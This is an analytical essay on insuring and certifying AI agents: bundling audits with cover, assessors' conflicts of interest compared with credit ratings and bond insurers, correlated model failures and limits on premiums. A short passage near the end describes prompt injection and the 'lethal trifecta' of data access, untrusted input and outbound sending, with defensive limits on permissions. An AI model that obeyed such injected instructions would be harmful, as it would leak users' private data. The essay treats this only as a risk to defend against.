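Insurance Journal mentions no audit, test or certificate that a business needs before it can buy the policy. Cowbell may well ask applicants about their safeguards, as cyber insurers do. A small shop probably couldn't justify a five-figure certification, so a policy that doesn't require one may be the only kind it can buy. If the premium depends only on the shop's size and industry, the cover will weaken the shop's reason to test, as a flat premium did for the retailer. The definition of an incident might offset this a little, because a business that never recorded what its agent was allowed to do would have trouble showing that the agent exceeded those limits.

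### The case for bundling

Bundling can save money because the insurer can use the results of tests the vendor has already paid for to find faults, and so set a premium at almost no extra cost. This matters most for small policies, whose premiums would never cover the cost of a proper inspection. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use existing audit reports to speed up underwriting.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that logs of what AI agents do at each step can help both to price cover and to prevent losses. In a simulated set of customers, an insurer that charged one price per product was off by an average of about $17,700. With the logs and information about each customer, the average error fell to $569. On 1,000 real records of coding agents, using the logs to decide when to review or block an action cut the average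 loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The researchers calculated losses using their own rules, not real claims, so the results may not hold in practice.

Testing, certification and cover don't have to come from one company. An insurer can read an independent tester's report, as Armilla does with outside certificates. The saving comes from sharing the evidence, and common ownership helps only if the evidence would otherwise stay confidential or come in a form the insurer can't use.

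Bundling could also improve the tests, because claims show which tests predict losses. An assessor that never sees a claim can keep using a useless test for years. AIUC already bases its tests on a database of incidents, including the Air Canada case, and claims would add the small failures that never reach the news. Kvist and Dattani cite Underwriters Laboratories, which American insurers funded to test electrical products after wiring began causing house fires. Its testers could learn from the insurers' records of past failures.

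Insurers would at first be slow to learn how well test scores predict claims. Suppose agents that score in the bottom half on some test have a 7.5% chance of a claim each year, and those in the top half have a 2.5% chance. That would be a very good test, but an insurer would still need to follow about 290 agents in each half for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 insured agents in total, it would need about three years, and by then most of them would run on different models. Insurers could learn faster by pooling their claims data, which Trout and colleagues also recommend.

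The founders mainly argue that an assessor who pays for mistakes is more believable. Labenz asked them about the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. Kvist answered that an agency such as Moody's lost only trust when its ratings proved wrong, whereas AIUC has money at stake through the insurance. This is a good argument within limits, because a tester that earns the same fee whatever happens can attract customers by being lenient, and a share in the insurers' losses makes leniency more expensive. How much more expensive depends on the size of that share relative to the certification fees. AIUC risks part of its commission, while the insurers pay the claims.

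### What a buyer can learn from proof of insurance

A retailer choosing between two AI agents to handle refunds might ask each vendor for proof of insurance. At a minimum, this shows that money will be available if the agent causes a covered loss, which is useful when the vendor is a start-up with few assets. It may also be evidence that the agent works well, depending on how the insurer chose its customers.

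In the earlier example, 10 out of 100 agents were faulty, and a strict test cut the faulty share to 3.4%. If an insurer covers only agents that pass this test, 3.4% of insured agents are faulty. If it covers anyone who applies, and makers of faulty agents are twice as likely to apply, the share rises to about 18%, and the retailer would do better to pick a vendor at random than to pick an insured one.

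The buyer also has to check that the certificate covers the agent they are buying. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and that vendors decide which of their agents to certify. ElevenLabs describes the millions of voice agents its customers have built on its platform as up to 75% of the way to certification, so the company's own certification doesn't extend to them. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions and tools the audit covered and to see the results of the latest quarterly test.

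Economists have long studied the related question of what buyers can infer from a warranty. Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that warranties can reveal quality because a promise to pay for failures costs a maker less when the product is good. Makers of good products will therefore offer a warranty, and buyers can assume the worst about any maker who doesn't.

Suppose half of all vendors sell a good refund agent, with a 5% chance of a $1,000,000 failure each year, and half sell a bad one, with a 10% chance. Buyers can't tell them apart, but will pay $80,000 a year more for an agent whose vendor promises to cover the failure. What the promise reveals depends on who pays for it:

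| Who stands behind the promise | Yearly cost to a good vendor | Yearly cost to a bad vendor | Who makes the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor alone | $50,000 | $100,000 | Good vendors only |
| An insurer that doesn't test and charges everyone the average | $75,000 | $75,000 | Both |
| An insurer that tests and charges the expected loss | $50,000 | $100,000 | Good vendors only |
| An insurer that tests and adds 25% | $62,500 | $125,000 | Good vendors only |

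If the insurer doesn't test, the promise still compensates buyers, but they can't use it to distinguish good vendors from bad ones. Testing makes that possible again. The 25% loading also helps, because it costs the bad vendor twice as much as the good one.

### Bauer's model

In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) models professional firms, such as groups of radiologists, that use AI and differ in how often their staff catch its mistakes. Clients can't see this skill. A firm can promise to pay damages when a mistake gets through, which costs a skilled firm less, but the promise is worth only as much as the client can collect from the firm and its insurer. Bauer works out how much the insurer adds to the promise's value.

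Let W be the firm's own capital, K the most the insurer will pay, and λ the loading. Let q be the precision of the insurer's audit, meaning the probability that it reveals how skilled the firm is. When it doesn't, the insurer charges a standard premium. For one promise, the largest possible gap between what it costs an unskilled firm and what it costs a skilled one is

difference in their chances of having to pay × [W + (1 + λ)qK]

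The firm's own money counts in full, but the insurer's money counts only to the extent that the insurer checks. Clients can infer skill from the promise whenever the extra amount they will pay falls between the two firms' costs, so a wider gap between those costs lets the same promise work for a wider range of job sizes. If the insurer doesn't check at all, q is zero and K has no effect, however large it is.

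For example, the start-up with $400,000 can credibly promise only that much alone, but with $600,000 from an insurer it can promise to cover the whole $1,000,000 loss. A bad vendor is 5 percentage points more likely than a good one to have to pay in a given year. If the insurer doesn't test, both pay the same premium, so the bad vendor's expected cost is higher only by 5% of its own $400,000, or $20,000 a year, the same gap as without an insurer. With a perfect audit and a 25% loading, the bad vendor also pays a higher premium, and the gap grows to 5% of $1,150,000 ($400,000 + 1.25 × $600,000), or $57,500 a year.

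In Bauer's numerical example, W is 1.20, K is 1.80 and λ is 25%. The bracket equals 1.20 without an audit, 2.21 with an audit precision of 0.45 and 3.45 with a perfect audit. Raising K from 1.80 to 100 without an audit would leave it at 1.20. If the insurer charges skilled and unskilled firms the same, a larger promise costs both more, so it makes sense only for larger jobs. The extra capital therefore raises the biggest job for which a promise can reveal skill from 2.02 to 52.55, but this doesn't help because each promise still works for no wider a range of jobs than before.

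Bauer also finds that the insurer would not audit on its own, because audits cost money and would end the overcharging of skilled firms that makes the standard premium profitable. The firm and its clients gain from the audit, so one of them has to pay for it. AIUC's arrangement roughly follows this pattern, since the company that wants the certificate pays for the tests. In the model, insurance also reduces what a firm gains from becoming skilled, and an audit removes the part of this reduction that comes from overcharging.

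The results rest on restrictive assumptions. The main version has only two kinds of firm, although Bauer shows that a version with many kinds works similarly. Every firm chooses between one fixed promise and none, so a skilled firm can't stand out by promising more. Bauer also assumes that the audit has no systematic bias, which may be optimistic if the auditor uses the same AI models as the firm and misses the same mistakes, and that everyone cares only about average outcomes. Even under these assumptions, the promise may not separate skilled firms from unskilled ones, because there can be another stable outcome in which no firm makes it. Bauer chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

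Two further assumptions matter for AIUC and Armilla. The main version of the model keeps audit results private, but AIUC expects buyers to read the report. In an extension where clients see some of the results, they learn about skill from the audit itself and will pay less for the promise as a signal. A retailer that has read a good report on the refund agent would learn little more about the agent's quality from the policy, though it might still want the financial protection. The main version also assumes that the insurer accepts everyone, whereas AIUC insures companies that have earned its certificate. Bauer agrees that acceptance by a selective insurer can be informative, but leaves open whether a high limit from such an insurer would reliably identify the better firms.

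## Conflicts of interest when the assessor also sells the cover

Bauer's model assumes that the insurer's audit has no systematic bias. But an assessor that earns more when a vendor's agent passes may lean towards passing it. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zack Korman argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step, because it writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser agrees that this is the most important question about AIUC-1, but does not claim that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed.

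A conflict of interest is a reason to examine an assessor's work more closely, but it doesn't prove the work is bad. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, says a conflict doesn't automatically make a business model unacceptable, but firms must identify it, manage it and be able to show that they have done so. For AI assessors, a lot depends on how much money is involved.

### Passing a weak agent for the fee

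Suppose a vendor asks an assessor to certify its refund agent and arrange insurance for it. If the agent passes, the assessor earns a $50,000 fee and a $15,000 commission, and outside insurers collect a $100,000 premium. If it fails, the assessor earns nothing. The assessor's tests show that the agent has an expected loss of $250,000 a year. If the assessor passes it anyway, the insurers would lose an average of $150,000 on the policy, though they don't know it.

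Passing the agent brings the assessor $65,000. If it bears a share s of the insurers' underwriting loss, passing also costs it s × $150,000. It does better by failing the agent only if

s > 65,000 / 150,000

or about 43%. An assessor with a 20% share would still come out $35,000 ahead by passing it.

The threshold changes a lot with what the assessor would lose by failing this applicant:

| What the assessor loses by failing the agent | Share of the underwriting loss needed to deter a false pass |
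|---|---|
| The commission only, because the vendor pays the fee either way | 10% |
| The fee and the commission | 43% |
| The fee, the commission and $100,000 of other work for the vendor | 110%, so no share is enough |

Charging the fee regardless of the result greatly reduces the assessor's conflict of interest, at least if the vendor wouldn't take next year's business elsewhere after a bad result. Selling other work to the same client worsens the conflict, which is one reason the US restricts what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

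AIUC's founders answer that they bear losses because AIUC's pay depends on the insurers' profit. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) points out that this is a weaker incentive than an insurer has when it carries the whole risk itself. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it also has an interest in this market. An assessor that gets 20% of the insurers' profit effectively bears 20% of each extra loss as long as the insurers' AI business is profitable overall. Once that business is losing money, further losses cost the assessor nothing, because its share of the profit can't fall below zero.

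Kvist also said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that insurers would stop working with AIUC after large losses, which would put it out of business. This could be a much bigger deterrent than the lost commission. If the assessor's business is worth $20 million to its owners, even a 0.2 percentage point increase in the chance of losing the insurers would outweigh the $35,000 gain from a false pass. But this deterrent relies on reputation, and Kvist had said that reputation alone was not enough to keep Moody's honest. AIUC's case is somewhat better because insurers see every claim and have their own money at stake, so they should notice bad assessments sooner than bond investors did.

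The assessor can also require the vendor to fix the agent. If $40,000 of work would cut the expected loss to $80,000, the $100,000 premium becomes a fair price with a 25% loading, and the assessor can honestly collect its $65,000. So the temptation is strongest when a fault is expensive to fix or when the vendor has promised a customer the certificate within days. It may also be strong when an agent that already has a certificate fails a later test. Mindgard says AIUC publishes no procedure for this case.

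### Credit ratings

Zeltser calls credit ratings the closest precedent for AIUC-1. Bond issuers pay agencies such as Moody's to rate their bonds, just as AI vendors pay for their own certification. Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, blamed the inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis largely on the conflict of interest in this payment model and on "rating shopping", in which issuers look for the agency that will give the best rating (WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*).

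Some evidence suggests that the fees mattered. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Another study found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged mortgage-related securities more accurately than the team that dealt with issuers.

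John Coffee's *Ratings Reform* (2011) blames payment by issuers, the small number of large rating agencies, and the agencies' near-immunity from lawsuits, and concludes that they had too little incentive to get the ratings right. AIUC shares in the insurers' results, which answers part of this criticism, but AI vendors still choose their auditor and can pick the most lenient one. Sensiba lists six audit firms, including itself, that work with AIUC-1.

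Zeltser has seen the effects of this in SOC 2, a widely used report on software companies' security controls. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and some have damaged the report's credibility by promising "fast and easy" audits. AIUC runs the technical tests itself, which limits how much a lenient auditor can help a vendor, but only if AIUC is strict.

### Bond insurers, who had plenty to lose

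Having money at stake was not enough to make bond insurers judge mortgage securities better than the rating agencies did. Companies such as Ambac and MBIA promised to pay investors if a bond's issuer didn't, so they risked their own money whenever they misjudged a bond.

They nevertheless guaranteed some of the worst securities of the period, collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). To make one, a bank pooled the riskier slices of many mortgage securities and sold the pool in new slices, most of which got the top rating. The theory was that mortgages in different parts of the country wouldn't go bad together, but they did. Ambac alone had guaranteed $29.2 billion of these CDOs, according to Euromoney's *Structured finance market round up*.

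FCIC's *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the report of the official US inquiry into the financial crisis, lists Ambac, MBIA and the insurer AIG among the companies with the greatest losses. It says that they had "believed their own models" and kept the risk, as had Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which had put many of the CDOs together. These companies don't seem to have knowingly passed bad securities. They thought the securities were safe, and making an assessor bear part of the losses can't correct a mistake it doesn't know it is making.

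Bond insurers had money at stake, which should at least have made them look carefully. MBIA (2008) told Congress that it insured only what it expected to produce no losses even in a "worst probable case", and that nearly all deals also needed an investment-grade rating from the agencies, so its own assessment depended partly on theirs. Kamakura, a risk-management firm, quotes a *New York Times* report that MBIA later admitted in legal proceedings that it had not checked the quality of the underlying securities. MBIA said that more research would have meant charging much higher premiums.

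Kamakura's author, who used to work in the industry, thinks the bond insurers failed because they deliberately took on too much mortgage risk, not because they checked poorly. MBIA had told Congress that its portfolio was highly diversified. Either explanation weakens the claim that bearing losses is enough. The inquiry adds another reason to doubt it, since the guarantors and the rating agencies both collected fees based on the volume of securities sold. An employee with a yearly bonus can profit from a policy that ruins the company five years later.

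Bond insurers had guaranteed towns' and states' bonds for decades with few serious losses, so having money at stake may work well enough when an insurer understands the risk. AI agents are much less familiar. Suppose an assessor passes 50 agents that all use the same model, and each year there is a 2% chance that a fault in the model makes all of them fail at once. The assessor has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure in five years, and each year without one will make its tests look better than they are. AIUC seems aware of the danger, since its *Response to Consultation* warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence".

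Buyers also have to judge the insurer, and in 2008 they relied on the same agencies to do so. Moody's had thought MBIA was unlikely to run short of capital and Ambac's risk was moderate. It later cut Ambac's rating by three notches and MBIA's by five (*Moody's slashes Ambac, MBIA ratings*). Eric Dinallo, New York's insurance superintendent, told Congress that total reliance on rating agencies was "not prudent", and suggested that regulators analyse the bond insurers' risks themselves (Dinallo (2008), in *Testimony of the New York State Insurance Department*).

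### A standard that is cheap to check

An assessor that writes its own standard can fill it with requirements that are easy to check. An auditor can verify a written incident plan in minutes, but needs a drill to find out whether staff could stop a runaway refund agent at 3 a.m. Zeltser warns that companies can meet some of AIUC-1's requirements on safety and harm to society with documents alone.

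Economic theory suggests that a certifier may prefer a standard that reveals very little. Alessandro Lizzeri's 1999 article *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* models a certifier that can learn a seller's quality perfectly and chooses its fee and how much to tell buyers. Buyers know the certifier's disclosure rule, and sellers decide whether to pay the fee.

Suppose vendors' refund agents are worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to a buyer, with every value equally likely. If the certifier publishes each agent's exact value, only vendors with good agents will pay. At the most profitable fee, $25,000, vendors whose agents are worth over $50,000 get certified. The rest sell theirs for $25,000, the average value of an uncertified agent. The certifier earns an average of $12,500 per vendor.

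Now suppose that the certifier gives every vendor who pays the same certificate and publishes nothing else. If all vendors pay, a certified agent sells for the average value, $50,000. Buyers assume that an agent without a certificate is worthless and offer nothing for it, so every vendor will pay a fee of up to $50,000. At that fee, the certifier earns four times as much as before, while buyers learn nothing about which agents are better.

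In versions of Lizzeri's model where some products are worse than useless, the certifier may reveal little more than whether quality is above a minimum standard. Competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. Lizzeri's certifiers follow the rule they announce, but real ones can announce a strict rule and apply it loosely. That is why the result on competition seems to conflict with the history of credit ratings, where competition let issuers shop for favourable ratings.

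Making the assessor bear a share of the losses would only partly fix this conflict. An insurer that pays claims wants detailed test results so that it can set the premium, but it has no need to show them to buyers. It also cares most about harms that its policies cover. For example, a requirement that protects couriers from false accusations won't save it money if the policy excludes such claims.

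AIUC's best defence is that outsiders help write the standard. Dattani said on the podcast that AIUC takes advice every quarter from companies that build agents, large businesses that buy agents, and academic researchers. Buyers in particular have reason to object to requirements that don't protect them. He also argued that insurers don't want pointless requirements, because customers would refuse to pay for them. That is true, but customers may also object to useful requirements that are expensive.

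### Claims data kept from rivals

A company that both tests and insures AI agents will learn from its claims data which tests predict losses. If it shares the data, rivals can copy its prices and tests. If it doesn't, other assessors will keep using tests that don't work, and buyers can't check whether certified agents fail less often.

There is a serious argument for secrecy, because collecting good data costs money and an insurer that had to give them away immediately might not collect them. But for AI, secrecy does a lot of harm because each insurer has so few claims. In the earlier example of an insurer with 200 agents, pooling data with two others of the same size would cut the time needed to check a very good test from about three years to one.

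Some AI insurers say they favour sharing data. *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (Wahl, 2026), written on behalf of Armilla, endorses involving insurers in sharing data and developing standards. AIUC has proposed a common way of classifying AI incidents and near misses, which would make different companies' records comparable. Neither company commits in these proposals to publishing its own claims data.

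### Faults that nobody writes down

A vendor may also hide things from an assessor who can raise its premium or help an insurer refuse a claim. Suppose the vendor has full cover and its agent has a fault that would cost $60,000 to fix and has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss this year. If the vendor's testers find the fault and report it, the premium rises by $125,000. If they write it down but don't tell the insurer, the insurer may refuse the claim, which would cost the vendor $100,000 on average. In both cases the vendor is better off fixing the fault. But if nobody looks for the fault, the vendor pays nothing and the insurer bears any loss.

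The vendor saves money by doing no more testing than the insurer requires. Moving the tests to a separate company would do little to change this, because there would still be a written report that the insurer could ask for.

Combining assurance and insurance can help insurers learn more about the risks they cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers as unable to see which models their customers use or whether those customers have the safeguards they claim. An insurer that gets AIUC's test results every quarter knows much more than one that relies on a questionnaire, and the vendor has less to gain from staying ignorant of faults that the tests will find anyway.

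After a failure, the insurer may prefer that nobody write down the cause. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied this in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), based on more than 60 interviews with insurers, lawyers, investigators and others. A company with cyber insurance often responds to an attack by first calling a lawyer from its insurer's approved list. The lawyer then hires the technical investigators, so that their work is more likely to fall under legal privilege, which lets a client withhold certain communications and documents from its opponents in court.

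American courts have sometimes ordered companies to hand over investigators' reports. Lawyers have responded by telling investigators to leave out recommendations, to limit who at the company sees the findings, and sometimes to write no final report. As a result, the company's engineers may never learn how to prevent the next attack. The insurer that supplied the lawyer also loses information it could have used to set premiums and choose requirements.

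The interviews can't show how many later attacks better reports would have prevented. Lawyers also have good reason to be cautious, since a frank report could help the company's opponents win a lawsuit. Still, the study describes how insurance can make assurance worse without anyone being careless. If the refund agent's insurer followed the same practice, its claims staff would save money by keeping the cause of a failure out of written reports, while AIUC's testers would need to know that cause to improve their tests.

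### Remedies and the problems they solve

No single remedy deals with all of these conflicts, and some of them work against each other.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate firms for testing and insurance | An assessor that profits from selling the policy or judges its own advice | The vendor may still choose and pay the tester |
| A required share of losses | An assessor that knowingly passes weak agents | Doesn't correct honest mistakes |
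| Random assignment and central payment | Vendors that shop for a lenient assessor | Someone has to run the pool |
| Published claims by certificate | A standard that is easy to pass, and secret claims data | Few claims in the early years |
| Protected incident reporting | Companies that hide or never record failures | May shield careless companies |

Separating the firms would end some obvious conflicts. AIUC, for example, helps companies fix their gaps before it tests them, so it partly judges its own advice. A British standard published in 2025, BS ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for firms that certify companies' management of AI, and Armilla's *UK AI audit standard aims to crack down on 'wild west' operators* (2025) says the standard covers conflicts of interest. But the standard applies to audits of management systems, so it wouldn't govern tests of an individual agent.

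Separating the assessor from the insurer is a weak remedy on its own. Rating agencies and bond insurers were separate companies, and the insurers copied the agencies' mistakes. Separation also removes the assessor's reason to care about claims, unless the insurers rather than the vendor hire it.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises proposals for the government to license private organisations to certify the developers of the most advanced AI, because developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers. Connecticut has already created a pilot that allows up to five such organisations, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire one. The essay instead proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that the insurers assessing developers would have their own capital at risk.

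This would reduce the temptation to pass weak systems, but the share of losses has to fall on whoever decides whether a system passes. AIUC launched with $15 million, so it couldn't pay 43% of a single $50 million loss ($21.5 million). The insurers could, so they would have to check AIUC's work or do the assessments themselves. A token share wouldn't be enough. According to the FCIC, investors once took CDO managers' stakes in their own deals as a sign of quality, but this meant less as the stakes shrank.

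The best evidence for any remedy comes from the trial in Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to get a yearly environmental audit. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports. But the factories chose and paid their auditors, often for less than it cost to take the pollution readings, so some auditors presumably made up the numbers.

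Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator that included all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. For a random half, they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a fixed fee that covered the cost of measuring pollution.
- Independent technicians rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning.
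- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other factories kept choosing and paying their auditors, and 29% of their audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. False reports were 80% less common in the group with the new rules. Auditors who worked for both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones.

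This is strong evidence that changing how auditors are hired and paid can reduce harm as well as improve reports. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so it isn't clear which mattered most. The rechecks may have been essential, and they would be harder to copy for AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney a week later, but two good testers may disagree about how often a refund agent will fail with real customers. The Gujarat regulator could also close or fine factories, so they had reason to worry about an honest report.

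AIUC could still try much of this with its six audit firms. It could assign vendors to them at random, pay a fixed fee from a common pool and have another firm repeat one audit in five. If an audit costs $50,000, the repeats would add $10,000 to the average cost. These steps would stop vendors from choosing a lenient auditor, but they wouldn't stop AIUC from being lenient in its own tests. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would go further by having an independent non-profit fund choose and pay the assessors of general-purpose AI. Supporters of outside checks haven't settled who should hire the assessors. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises OpenAI for proposing that developers hire their own auditors, but according to AI Frontiers, developers would usually hire their own under the model Fathom promotes.

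Insurers could test the standards directly by publishing, for each certificate, how many agents held it, how much customers used those agents, and how many claims followed. If 200 agents hold a certificate and each has a 5% chance of a claim in a year, insurers should expect about 10 claims, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 4 to 16. Buyers could therefore spot a terrible certificate fairly soon, but would need years to tell a good one from an average one. Insurers should also publish the claims they refuse, since otherwise they could improve a certificate's record by paying fewer claims.

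Claims data miss the failures that companies never report. LawAI describes how this held back cyber insurance. Companies kept attacks quiet because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputation, so insurers at first sold mostly cover for data breaches, which state laws required companies to report. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods suggest giving investigations their own legal protection, so that companies no longer need a lawyer to control them, and requiring companies to disclose certain technical findings. AIUC's proposal for incident reports would also protect confidential and legally privileged information. For the refund agent, legal protection of this kind could keep the vendor's written analysis of a failure out of court but leave the conversation logs available, so that a courier the agent had falsely accused could still use them to sue.

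## Whether the experience of cyber insurance carries over to AI

Cyber insurers got many companies to buy security products, but most never learned to charge a well-protected company less than a careless one. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, expect AI insurers to repeat this. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Data on AI losses are scarce and soon go out of date.
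2. Finding out how safe a company's AI system is takes expensive technical work.
3. Insurers competing for customers will skip that work.
4. Insurers will therefore set premiums by size and industry, and a company that makes its AI safer will pay about as much as before.

If this is right, insurance could make AI failures more common. In the earlier example, when the retailer had full cover at a premium that ignored prevention, it spent nothing on prevention and failed twice as often. Trout replied to Schwarcz and Wolff in 2026, disputing some of their premises and arguing that insurance can reduce harm even if their conclusion is true.

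### Tests in place of loss data

Companies have little reason to publicise their AI failures, so the known cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. Sometimes nobody knows that AI was involved. If a criminal uses AI to write malicious software, for example, the victim and its insurer may never find out (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Old data can also mislead. Ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised cyber insurers so much that they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

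Trout answers that every new risk lacks loss data, and that AI is easier to learn about than most. For example, testers can attack a live AI system at little cost, while stress-testing a working nuclear reactor is expensive.

This reply works better for accidents than for attacks, since tests can't predict how many people will attack. A tester can estimate how often the refund agent misleads ordinary customers by replaying a sample of last month's conversations and counting the errors. Accidents also don't adapt to a company's defences the way criminals do. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that this could in theory make AI losses easier to predict than cyber losses, but think AI is changing too fast for it to help outside narrow uses. They make exceptions for crashes of self-driving cars, which are hard to hide, and for guarantees of a narrow system's performance.

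The refund agent seems close to these exceptions, since the retailer could find most wrong refunds in its payment records. Rare disasters are much harder to test for, which is a problem for Trout's view, since he expects insurance to do the most good with those losses.

### Whether insurers will use the tests

Cheap tests would weaken the second premise, but competing insurers might still ignore the results, as cyber insurers seem to have done with security scores. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and customers to press AI insurers for light assessments too. They also note that most insurers lack the staff for thorough ones.

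Trout points out that some cyber insurers now scan their customers continuously. AI vendors may also be more willing to accept strict tests, because they can show a good result to customers who are nervous about buying an agent. That may be why AIUC can require tests every quarter. A retailer that uses an agent in its own shop doesn't have this incentive, because it has no one to show the results to.

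### Minimum standards and crude premiums

An insurer that can't price safety precisely can still refuse to cover companies that lack basic safeguards. Trout suggests requiring protection against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the AI system reads. Schwarcz and Wolff object that experts agree on little beyond general ideas such as audits and red teaming, so insurers may require the wrong safeguards.

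At least one useful requirement seems fairly clear, which is that an agent should not combine three abilities: reading private data, reading text from strangers and sending information out. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discusses it. Filters stop about 95% of known attacks, but the only sure defence is to remove one of these abilities. The refund agent has all three if it can look up orders, read customers' messages and email anyone. The retailer could let it email only the address on the order, and an underwriter could check this from a list of the agent's permissions.

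Insurers couldn't simply reuse their cyber questionnaires. They would need to ask about safeguards against the AI's own errors as well as against attacks. Multi-factor authentication keeps a thief out of an employee's account, but it does nothing when an AI agent tells an honest customer the wrong return period. Ordinary security still matters for attacks on AI systems. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 97% of companies that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application lacked access controls for their AI.

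Trout also argues that crude premiums can help because they rise with use. In the first example, wrong refunds cost an average of 20 cents per conversation, so an insurer with a 25% loading would charge 25 cents. Suppose a start-up can pay only 40% of the claims against it. Without insurance, it expects to pay 8 cents per conversation in claims, so it will run its agent even for conversations that earn 10 cents. If it had to insure at 25 cents, it would stop using the agent for those conversations. If they made up 300,000 of its million conversations, failures would fall from 1,000 a year to 700, with no change in the failure rate per conversation.

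The same premium would barely affect a retailer that pays for its own failures, because it already counts the full 20 cents as a cost. The benefit also depends on insurers charging by use. Many cyber insurers base premiums on revenue, which is a poor measure of use at a start-up that gives its agent away to win customers.

### When one model fails everywhere

Insurers can normally cover one customer's losses with the premiums of customers who had few or none. This fails if thousands of companies build on the same model and an update breaks all their agents in the same week. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

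Leung and colleagues test such failures against six traditional criteria for insurable risks and find that they don't meet three: the losses aren't independent, the largest possible loss has no clear limit, and few customers would pay a premium that covered the worst case. Ordinary false statements by an AI system meet all six, because one company's mistake is usually unrelated to another's.

To see why the premium rises, suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It holds enough money to pay all claims in 199 years out of 200, and its investors want a 10% return on the capital they put up. The table leaves out the insurer's other costs.

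| How the losses are linked | Claims the insurer must be able to pay | Premium per company |
|---|---|---|
| Each company fails independently | 32 | $21,100 |
| Four models, each shared by 250 companies | 250 | $40,900 |
| One model shared by all | 1,000 | $109,100 |

The expected loss is $20,000 per company in every row. The rest of the premium pays for capital that the insurer doesn't need in most years. Spreading customers across four models lowers the premium a lot, but only a few companies make leading models, so an insurer can't spread them much further. An insurer could also meet a one-in-200 standard while holding no capital for a shared fault that it expects once in 300 years.

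CSIS thinks this makes AI quite different from cyber risk, where a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. The contrast seems overstated. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that many companies rely on Windows or Amazon's cloud, and CSIS itself compares a model failure to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty security update crashed computers around the world. Cyber insurers have responded by limiting how much cover they sell and excluding some catastrophes.

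Shared faults also change who can prevent a loss. The retailer can't repair the model, and the developer's contract typically caps what the retailer can recover. An insurer that pays the retailer's claim usually takes over only the retailer's rights, so the cap also limits what the insurer can recover. The developer therefore doesn't pay most of the cost.

The retailer can still limit what a faulty model can do. An ordinary program that blocks refunds outside the retailer's refund policy would work even if the model failed completely. In the last row of the table, if a company no longer shared the risk, an insurer could cut its premium by up to $109,100, more than five times the company's expected loss. Correlated losses thus give insurers a strong reason to reward such safeguards, if they sell the cover at all. Leung and colleagues expect insurers to start with special limits or exclusions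 for failures at a model provider.

### More use at the same failure rate

Insurance could also increase the total number of failures by encouraging more companies to use AI. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of 300 companies over 300 days. A language model decided whether each company would use AI, which of four vendors it would choose and whether it would insure. To generate realistic losses, the researchers had an AI agent carry out 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, and converted its errors into monetary losses.

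The simulation ran with and without insurance, using three random seeds (starting points for its random choices). On average, 84.4% of companies were using AI at the end with insurance, compared with 75.0% without it. Total bankruptcies across the three runs were 4 with insurance and 13 without, or an average of 1.33 and 4.33 per run. These counts are small, and three runs are too few to show how much the results depend on chance.

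The simulation doesn't test whether insured companies become careless, because it held moral hazard constant and gave both markets the same underlying risks. If failures rise in proportion to the number of users, the insured market would have about 13% more failures. Failures per user would have to fall by about 11% to keep the total the same. Fewer companies also go bankrupt in the insured market, so more of them keep using AI.

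More AI failures wouldn't necessarily make the public worse off, because AI may do useful work and the staff it replaces may have made mistakes too. A regulator who counts only AI incidents could see the number rise after insurance became common and wrongly conclude that companies had stopped taking care.

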